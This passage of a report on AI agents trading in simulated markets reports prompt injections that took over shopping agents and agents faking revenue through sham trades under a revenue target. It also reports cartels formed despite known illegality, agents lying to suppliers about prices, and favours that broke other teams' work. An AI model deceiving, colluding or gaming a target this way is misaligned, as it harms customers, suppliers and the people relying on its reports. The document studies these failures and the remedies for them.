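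Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals liked less, so that everyone would get one. Most people would probably approve of this in a book exchange among colleagues, but someone who hires an agent to negotiate a salary might not want it to make concessions for the good of the group.

The same article reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching fair outcomes. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent. It has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules the agent must follow.

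## Marketplaces with many buyers and sellers

The bicycle seller already knew who wanted the bicycle. In a larger market, an agent has to find a trading partner as well as agree on terms. It may never meet the right partner, or it may settle for a worse one first.

Suppose three agents each want to buy an hour of computing, and three others each have an hour to sell. The table lists the buyers from highest to lowest valuation and the sellers from lowest to highest cost.

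| Rank | Buyer's valuation | Seller's cost | Surplus if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3 | $7 |
| 2 | $8 | $6 | $2 |
| 3 | $5 | $9 | −$4 |

The largest possible surplus is $9, from the top two rows. It doesn't matter how these buyers and sellers are paired. If the $10 buyer trades with the $6 seller and the $8 buyer with the $3 seller, the gains are $4 and $5, which also add up to $9. But to reach that total, the $5 buyer and the $9 seller must not trade.

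Any single price between $6 and $8 achieves this. At $7, the two buyers gain $3 and $1, and the two sellers gain $4 and $1. Below $6 there are more buyers than sellers, and above $8 there are more sellers than buyers. Economists call a price that balances the number of buyers and sellers a clearing price.

Without a common price, the surplus depends more on chance. If each buyer meets one seller at random and they trade whenever both can gain, the surplus averages $7 over the six possible pairings, an efficiency of 78%. In the worst case, the $10 buyer meets the $9 seller, the $8 buyer meets the $6 seller and the $5 buyer meets the $3 seller. All three pairs trade, more than would at a common price, but the surplus is only $5.

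### Double auctions

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices. Most centralised financial markets use one, as *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) notes. In the continuous version, buyers can publicly post bids and sellers can publicly post asking prices at any time. A trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price, and whichever offer came first sets the price.

Suppose the $8 buyer opens with a bid of $5 and the $10 buyer outbids it with $6.50. The $3 seller accepts. The remaining sellers have costs of $6 and $9, so the $8 buyer has to raise its bid, and might agree on $7 with the $6 seller. Neither the $5 buyer nor the $9 seller can trade at these prices without a loss. None of the agents needed to know anyone else's valuation or cost.

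In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat contrast two early experiments with people. In 1948, Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle. Prices swung widely, and the traders realised only a fraction of the surplus. In 1962, Vernon Smith made all bids, asking prices and trades public. Prices quickly approached the clearing price, and the traders realised nearly the whole surplus.

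Economists can only partly explain this success. The usual argument for efficiency assumes that the market has already reached the clearing price. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that repeated double auctions keep returning close to an equilibrium if traders always bid what the goods are worth to them. The proof does not cover bid shading. As when one buyer bargains with one seller, shading mainly threatens the least valuable trades. Here it could prevent the trade between the $8 buyer and the $6 seller, which would gain them $2 in total.

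### Random traders

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested how much of this success depends on skilful traders by replacing people with programs that bid at random. According to Ladley's survey of such models, the study compared markets of 12 programs with markets of 12 business students. Programs that could bid any amount did not trade efficiently. But when Gode and Sunder stopped them from buying above their valuation or selling below their cost, efficiency rose to nearly 100%.

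The example above shows why this is possible. If each buyer bids a random amount between zero and its valuation, the $10 buyer bids highest 55% of the time, the $8 buyer 35% and the $5 buyer 10%. The agents that ought to trade therefore usually do so without trying to.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction. Gjerstad and Shachat object that the ban on losing trades is a minimal form of rationality in the traders, not a market rule, since no auctioneer could enforce it without knowing what the goods are worth to each buyer. They also found that prices never settled in these simulations. Prices varied about five times as much as in markets with people. When programs learned which offers others tend to accept, prices were about as steady as they were with people.

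Small details of the rules also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* traces the high efficiency partly to an overlooked assumption about when traders submit new offers. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) examined price ceilings set above the clearing price. These ceilings should have no effect in theory, but they do in laboratory markets, and Gode and Sunder's random traders reproduced much of that effect.

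A double auction may therefore suit AI agents that are poor negotiators, as long as they refuse losing trades. To recognise a losing trade, an agent has to know its own costs and valuations. An overconfident bidder like those in MarketBench would sell below its true cost without realising it.

### Barter and money

Every example so far has used money. Without it, two agents can swap only if each wants what the other has, which economists call a coincidence of wants. Suppose agent A has a dataset and wants a translation, B has a translation and wants computing time, and C has computing time and wants the dataset. A three-way exchange would satisfy everyone, but no swap between two of them would satisfy both. If each of *N* agents has a different good and wants one of the others at random, the chance that the agent holding what you want also wants what you have is 1/(*N* − 1), or 9% with 12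 agents.

Imas and Krishnan tested whether language models could overcome this problem by trading, and published the results on Alex Imas's website. Each agent started with one good, wanted another and could take one action per round. Barter worked with two agents, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. Adding a central planner raised the rate only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also helped little, and the IOUs never circulated as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why that would be sensible.

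Imas and Krishnan then added money and a central exchange where agents could post bids and offers. Every agent got what it wanted. The amount of work grew only in proportion to the number of agents, not the number of possible pairs. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

This is good evidence that the rules mattered, because the agents' task stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for money in particular, because money and the exchange were introduced together. In the run with eight agents, prices also stayed fixed, so they gave no information about scarcity. The experiment also doesn't show that planning fails in general. The exchange satisfied everyone, so a complete solution existed, and a planner with a list of what each agent had and wanted could have found it by giving each good to the agent that wanted it.

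Credit might also work better under other rules. In economic theory, traders need money only if they have trouble committing to repay one another and checking one another's records. A platform could address both problems by enforcing debts and publishing every agent's record.

Prices can also ration attention. Imas and Krishnan's follow-up, *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. A language model that read customers' own descriptions of what they wanted produced better matches than a standard form did. But when every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48% to 2%. They answered about a fifth as many requests as before, and welfare fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. Shahidi and colleagues expected this kind of congestion when messages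 are easy to send, and the simulation supports their suggestion of charging for them.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated consumer market, built at Microsoft, with AI agents on both sides. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. An assistant can search a directory, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. It starts without information about which businesses meet its customer's needs or what they charge. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

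Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The score for a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $20, the customer's score is $22 for buying a suitable one at $18 and -$15 for buying an unsuitable one at $15. Bansal and colleagues add up these scores and compare the total with the optimum, where every customer buys from the cheapest suitable business. The total leaves out what businesses earn, so a lower price raises it without increasing the combined surplus of customers and businesses.

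With an ordinary keyword search, which returned businesses in pages of ten, the proprietary models did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring amenities. The proprietary models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the search instead returned the three best businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. The smaller open-weight models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b also did well with this perfect search but much worse with the ordinary one. Qwen3-14b did badly with both, sometimes buying from several businesses indiscriminately and sometimes stopping before paying.

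Customers did worse when the search returned more businesses. With 100 results instead of three, their welfare in the larger restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, but this didn't improve its choices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers may then arrive first.

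The first offer to arrive had a large advantage. Assistants accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, accepted 60% of first offers and 13% of third offers when hiring contractors. If agents behave this way, businesses gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices or quality. But a customer loses nothing when an assistant takes the first of several equally good offers, so these percentages do not measure how much the habit harms customers.

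Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could win customers by deception. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of the AI system that reads it. The stronger injections were written as emergency alerts about competitors.

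| Model | False awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version won 1.6 of 3 payments on average in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the deceptive business | Often won all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | More payments, especially for awards and reviews | Often won all payments |
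| Qwen3-4b | More payments, especially for awards and reviews | Often won all payments |

Resisting deception and shopping carefully are evidently separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive but also among the quickest to accept a first offer. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study and may do better at either.

### A town where prices barely moved

A market with eager buyers who have money can still work badly if nobody changes the prices. In a double auction, new buyers move the price by bidding. If a fourth buyer with a valuation of $9 joins the example above, the clearing price rises from between $6 and $8 to between $8 and $9, and the $8 buyer drops out. In a shop with a price list, the owner has to notice the extra demand and change the price.

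Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated 100 agents who worked, shopped and ran businesses in a district of Pokhara, Nepal. In most runs, the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. When tourists arrived twelve times as often, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. But wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus.

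Money given directly to the agents did not circulate either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of the money 13 days later. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The design explains some of this. More tourists did not automatically create a need for more workers, so nothing forced wages up. Menus started with fixed prices, which owners could change, but agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners of this option would help.

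Switching the model to gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and changed every other measured outcome, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. Agents of both kinds kept inviting one another to talk, although about 95% of these invitations failed, mostly because the platform limited simultaneous conversations. This limit was a flaw in the rules, but the agents didn't adapt to it even after thousands of error messages.

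### A supply chain of six firms

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in a simulated coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. For 90 simulated days, the agents posted listings, made offers and wrote to one another, each trying to maximise its own firm's profit. The model under test ran one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table gives average profits over three runs, in thousands of dollars. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

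| Model running the roaster | Roaster | Rival roaster | Farmers | Retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | −1.0 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
| Simple rule-based program | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 34.8 |

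Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most for its own firm, but the six firms together earned about $10,000 more when GPT-6 Astra ran the roaster. Sonnet offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, and paid about $4 per kilogram while other models paid $5 to $7. The farmers had only two roasters to sell to, so they could not easily refuse. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that much of Sonnet's lead was a transfer from its suppliers. Three runs per model are too few to settle the exact ranking, and the totals leave out what consumers gained.

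Even Sonnet earned only about half of the $33,400 that Sugiura and colleagues estimate a roaster could make. Their estimate is optimistic and assumes that farmers sell at cost, so some of the shortfall is profit that farmers kept rather than value that the market failed to create.

In these runs, no model under test contacted the rival roaster. That changed when Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days and threatened to replace any agent that missed it. GPT-6 Astra then suggested that the two firms each sell the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue without creating any value. A second GPT-6 Astra agreed to such a trade in all three runs, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in two of three, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. The agents were good at finding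 partners and agreeing on terms, but the target rewarded sales instead of surplus.

Adding a single sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped these trades between the two GPT-6 Astra agents. The agents then tried to meet the target by selling real coffee below cost.

### Agents, rules or missing information

Comparisons that change one factor at a time are the best way to find out why a market performed poorly. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum when they received a list of the best businesses, so most of their losses with ordinary search came from missing information. Qwen3-14b failed with both the list and ordinary search, which suggests that the model itself was the problem. In the barter experiment, new rules raised the success rate from less than half to 100%, though more capable agents might have arranged three-way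 exchanges without them.

Longer lists made results worse because the agents handled the extra options badly and the rules let them accept an offer before the others had arrived, not because the agents lacked information. A platform could hold all offers until a deadline and show them together, as a sealed-bid auction does. This would probably help, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of a list.

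In the simulated town, the agents and the rules both contributed to the problem, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing an exchange that updates prices automatically would show how much of the problem came from owners failing to react.

Better models should reduce some of these losses, but CoffeeBench suggests that the choice of model will still matter. All the models it tested date from 2026, yet changing the model at one of the six firms moved the firms' combined profit from $29,500 to $54,300.

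## Fraud, collusion and unstable prices

The agents in these marketplaces lost value mostly by searching badly, accepting the first offer or leaving prices unchanged. Agents that avoid these mistakes can still waste the gains from trade or take them from other people. A seller may do best by misdescribing its goods, and rival sellers by keeping prices high. Firms that each cut prices to win customers can bankrupt one another.

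### How bad goods drive out good ones

Sellers usually know more than buyers about what they are selling. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed that this alone can ruin a market, using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons".

Suppose ten agents each offer a dataset. Five are clean, and each of these is worth $10 to a buyer and costs its seller $7 to supply. The other five are full of errors, and each is worth $2 and costs $1. If buyers could tell them apart, all ten would sell, for a total surplus of $20. If they can't, a dataset is worth $6 to them on average, so they offer at most $6. The sellers of clean data would lose money at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only bad data is left and offer at most $2. The surplus falls from $20 to $5.

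Economists call this adverse selection, and it can set in suddenly. With seven clean datasets out of ten, the average value is $7.60 and the market works, but with six, the average falls to $6.80 and every clean seller leaves. Sellers have a reason to lie about quality, and such lies misled several of the shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace.

### One seller with many names

The usual remedy is reputation, because a seller that cheats gets a bad rating and loses future customers. This works only if bad ratings stay with the seller and good ratings come from real customers. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many identities, which can praise one another or replace one that has a bad record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities to vouch for itself. Another agent checking the records could mistake it for a supplier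 with many independent endorsements.

*AgentValve* (2026) reports that attackers can cheaply inflate reputation scores in open markets that use ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and tracking their reputations. The median cost of pushing a score past the level that counts as trustworthy was between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how a Sybil attack affects a market. In their "Lemon Market", 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity. Buyers saw a few listings at a time, each showing the percentage of the seller's last ten votes that were positive. New identities started at 80%, and the dishonest agent replaced any that fell below 30%.

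A poor car was worth $5,000 and a mint one $50,000. A buyer who paid $30,000 for a poor car lost $25,000, as much as it could gain from buying five mint cars at $45,000 each. With three false identities, the dishonest agent took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. That is low for an agent running three quarters of the sellers, but buyers protected themselves partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers lost business too. The false identities' ratings fell to 40% or 50% while honest sellers' ratings stayed near 100%, but buyers didn't use this warning consistently.

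Karten and colleagues then told buyers to check whether the price and rating fitted the description, and to look for patterns across listings. When the dishonest agent used six false identities, these instructions cut its share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for spotting fraud, buying well and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose only from 88% to 92%, but the number of false identities more than doubled during training. The trained buyer bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so some of its success may come from general caution.

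A more direct remedy is to make extra identities useless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. AgentValve instead limits how much each agent trusts another. If honest agents have extended $5 of trust in total to members of a fraudulent group, the group can exploit at most $5, even if it adds a thousand members that all vouch for one another. *Anduin* (2026) computes ratings from customers' past payments, because few customers leave ratings voluntarily and faking a payment record costs money. Tying agents to principals gives the strongest protection, but somebody has to verify the principals, and the operators of an open market may be unwilling to do so.

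### A mediator that delivers both sides of a trade

Sellers can also cheat by taking payment and delivering nothing. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways to prevent this among 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods, losing 1 point per unit made, and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. The agents had to barter, and an agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing in return. Their instructions told them to care only about their own points.

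All the agents could exchange messages, and seven of the eight markets each had one more mechanism. After round 50, Ng and Shen added 4 programs that always cheated. They raised the total to 8 after round 100 and to 16 after round 150. The table shows the average honest agent's points.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades for both sides | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
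| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator did best. It was free to use, and neither side could cheat if both handed it the trade. Four of the seven mechanisms, including reputation scores, did worse than messages alone. Contracts were cumbersome, and the agents broke 21% of those that came due. Agents that had to pay to punish a cheater mostly left it to others.

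The mediator was already 41 points ahead of messages alone before any cheats arrived, so resisting cheats explains only part of its advantage. A lead of that size in each quarter of the run would account for almost half of the final gap.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models and refined their instructions six times. The most damaging version cited real trades and added claims that nobody could check, for instance that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also flooded honest agents with tempting proposals. In the 50 rounds after these attackers arrived, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less than in the run with simple cheats. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 13.3% less but remained profitable throughout.

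The evidence that the market survived is more convincing than the estimate of exactly how much was lost. Ng and Shen ran each version once, and their first, crude attack appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%, possibly because the attackers were extra trading partners. They also attacked only the market with the mediator, so we don't know how the other mechanisms would have performed under attack. A larger limitation is that every unit of a good was identical. A mediator can ensure that a dataset is delivered, but it can't prevent adverse selection unless it can also determine whether the data is clean.

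### When high prices can last

Sellers can also capture gains from trade by not competing with each other, without deceiving anyone. Suppose two agents sell the same service. Each earns 20 a day if both charge the competitive price, and 50 if both charge a high price. If one charges the high price, the other can earn 90 that day by undercutting it.

On a single day, undercutting pays. But if the agents meet every day, each can threaten to charge the competitive price forever once the other cheats. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much an agent values a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price high is worth

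50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

while cheating is worth 90 today and 20 on every later day:

90 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping the price high is at least as good if 50 ≥ 90(1 − δ) + 20δ, which means δ ≥ 40/70, or about 0.57. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating once. More sellers make high prices harder to sustain. If five sellers shared the same total profits, each would earn 20 from colluding and 8 from competing. If a cheat could still take 90 for a day, the threshold would rise to about 0.85. High prices are easier to sustain when agents see and respond to each other's prices within minutes. Almost no time then passes between cheating and punishment, so δ is close to 1.

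Sellers that agree on a minimum price can have an incentive to undercut it. In a simulated vending-machine business, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The cut cost it one cent per bottle and made it the cheapest seller.

### Experiments on pricing by language models

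Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. Earlier research had found that simpler learning programs could end up charging high prices, but only after long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that the study tested whether language models, which need no such training, would do the same without being designed to collude. The GPT-4 agents quickly raised prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down.

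*Sticky Collusion* (2026) repeated the experiment on a small scale with GPT-6 Luna. The competitive price was $1.47, and the two firms would have earned the most in total at $1.93. In three of five markets, both firms settled in a band around $1.93. In the other two, they charged even more than that, which hurt the firms as well as their customers. Replacing one firm's agent with a fresh copy usually ended the coordination, but this didn't help customers, because the new copy started with an even higher price.

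Real competitors are less alike than copies of one model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences affect collusion, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
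| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simple learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory. Short-sighted agents undercut their rivals, and an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't punish a price cut. The jump to 36% with three sellers doesn't fit, although three sellers did take longer to coordinate than two. A difference in model size gave little protection against collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

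Markets therefore seem most dangerous when identical agents compete, there are few sellers and price data is shared. Pressure for profit could increase the danger. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process rewrote agents' instructions to increase their profits. The agents then kept prices high more steadily, including in markets they had not seen before.

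### Are the high prices enforced?

The theory is that the threat of punishment keeps prices high, but a high price doesn't prove that anyone would carry out the threat. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests this directly by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing how its rival behaves in the copy and in the original. If both firms charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that enforces the high price might match the full cut, while a rival that only maximises its immediate profit would lower its price by only about 29% to 44% as much.

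Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. Many of the others followed crude rules. For example, their prices moved closer to or further from the competitive level when Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten. That change should make no difference to a firm that understands its market.

Training produced high prices both with and without a way to enforce them. A small model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to charge the monopoly price but didn't punish a rival for undercutting it. When trained against a rival that kept undercutting, the same model learned to match price cuts. Pairs of either version could earn the same cartel profits, but only the version that matched cuts could enforce them, and it did so in just four of nine training runs.

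Keppo and colleagues argue that this distinction matters little to customers, who pay too much whatever the agents' reasons. The harm is the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. Making price cuts harder for rivals to observe weakens a cartel that relies on punishing those cuts, but it doesn't help when agents misjudge the market. Those agents need better information, or they need to be replaced with better models.

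### Agreements and their detection

Some agents do make explicit agreements. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simulations in which three sellers could announce a price and a short message each turn. In one, they agreed from the start to fix the price at 15 and spoke of avoiding price wars. In the other, they reached the same price gradually, each explaining only that it wanted more profit while staying competitive. Competition law treats the two cases differently because it targets agreements. Tran and Yu point out that it may not cover high prices that firms arrive at without one.

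Sellers in one simulated double auction colluded much more when they could message each other, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents. Pressure from an authority figure increased collusion, and regulatory oversight reduced it. A platform could therefore block private messages between rivals, which would do little harm to honest trade. Hiding prices would make it harder for cartel members to notice when one of them cheats, but it would do more harm because buyers use public prices to find good deals.

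AI agents formed explicit cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, where they run competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could break US law but later coordinated anyway. The model also broke 11 truces with its rivals.

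Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. This suggests that developers can train the behaviour away, at least where the agreement is explicit and easy to recognise. But Opus 5.5 still deceived its suppliers. It told one that it was paying its current supplier $1.00 for sodas when the actual price was $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also avoided cartels and lied to suppliers, so a model's record on collusion is a poor guide to its honesty in other dealings.

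Secret or tacit collusion is harder to detect. A single firm's records can't reveal it, since each agent may have a reasonable explanation for its own prices. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites an experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price. Tran and Yu's test is more informative, but it requires access to the agents and a copy of the market, and a regulator would have to get both from the firms or the platform.

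### Price wars and bankruptcies

Markets have dangers besides too little competition. In Agent Bazaar's other market, "The Crash", five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm paid $1 per unit, $2 a day in fixed costs, and a tax on its cash. About 30 customers arrived each day, compared the prices of a few firms chosen at random, and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money closed for good.

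If the five firms shared the customers evenly and each customer bought one unit, a firm would need to charge about $1.33 to cover its costs, before tax. But each firm has an incentive to undercut the others, because when each customer compares three of the five firms, the cheapest firm appears in 60% of the comparisons and wins all of those customers. If every firm responds by lowering its price, they may all sell at a loss.

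Karten and colleagues measured how many firms went bankrupt, how far prices exceeded unit cost, how much the firms sold, and how much prices fluctuated. The table shows the results for three models, all since superseded, when customers compared three firms.

| Model running all five firms | Firms bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
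| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Customers gained briefly from the price war and then paid whichever firm survived more than three times the unit cost. The Claude firms kept their prices steady from the start. The rules were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the models.

One remedy was to tell some firms never to sell below cost and not to match rivals' price cuts. When customers saw only one firm's price, giving three of the five firms this instruction reduced bankruptcies to between 13% and 20%. When customers compared three firms, the remedy worked with Gemini only if all five firms followed the instruction, and 7% then went bankrupt. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the instruction, because a firm that prices above unit cost can still lose nearly every customer to a slightly cheaper rival.

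Training worked better. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on simulated markets and rewarded it for keeping the market healthy. Firm survival rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. The survival rate of untrained competitors in the same market also rose, from zero to 68%. But these competitors were copies of one fixed model, and the trained firm might do worse against rivals that learn to exploit its restraint.

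This remedy is also in tension with preventing collusion, because a firm that refuses to undercut its rivals is doing what a cartel member does. Karten and colleagues combine their measures into an Economic Alignment Score, which rewards few bankruptcies, steady prices, resistance to fraud, surviving markets and profits. Training raised the small model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of the 20 models tested. The score doesn't penalize high prices in themselves, so a stable cartel could do well on most of it. A price of twice the unit cost may be better for customers than a collapse followed by a monopoly, but the score doesn't measure how much of that price is necessary.

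### Similar models and larger shocks

Prices can also become unstable because many agents make the same decision at once. Imagine 100 trading agents that each have a 10% chance of selling when a piece of bad news arrives. If they decide independently, about 10 sell, and the typical deviation from that number is 3. If all 100 are copies that react identically, then nobody sells nine times out of ten, and once in ten times they all do. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is 30. Partial similarity is enough to matter. For *n* agents that each sell with probability *p*, and whose decisions have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

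*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.2, the standard deviation is almost 14.

A wave of selling lowers the price, and agents may respond by selling more. If every 1% fall leads to selling that lowers the price another 0.5%, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2%. If every 1% fall leads to a further 0.9% fall, the total is 10%. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes how models with similar training might produce such spirals, for example by all selling automatically once losses reach the same limit. It presents this as a plausible risk rather than an observed one.

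Agents running on different models are less independent than they look. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an estimate that ten forecasting models in a prediction market provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. It also cites a study in which traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike.

Agents that act alike destabilise a market when they share a mistake, but they stabilise it when they judge the asset's value correctly. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high, which pushed the price back towards that value. If this buying raises the price by 0.5% for every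 1% it remains down, an initial 1% fall shrinks to about 0.67%.

Using different models should make shared mistakes rarer, and Keppo and colleagues found that some kinds of variety also weaken collusion. But *Machine Spirits* (2026), which tested 15 language models, found that mixed groups could still produce large price swings without any outside shock, and that agents who successfully pursued their own profit sometimes made the swings worse. Almost all this evidence comes from simulations, since few researchers have observed such agents trading together in a live market.

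### Who pays for the traders' agreement

Agents that cooperate well can do more harm than agents that don't, if their agreement hurts people outside it. Suppose two agents sell a translation that costs them $3 to produce, and three customers would pay at most $10, $8 and $5. At a price of $4, all three buy, the sellers make a total profit of $3 and the customers gain $11. If the sellers agree to charge $8, the third customer drops out, the sellers' profit rises to $10 and the customers gain only $2. The agreement earns the sellers an extra $7 but costs the customers $9, so the total gain from trade falls by $2.

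Agents can harm others without being greedy. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did one another favours while working on shared software. When a favour could break an absent team's work, 43.9% of the favours did so. Penalising harmful favours reduced this to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer requests (70.5% instead of 77.5%). Telling agents exactly which change had broken something seemed to help them choose safer ways of granting favours.

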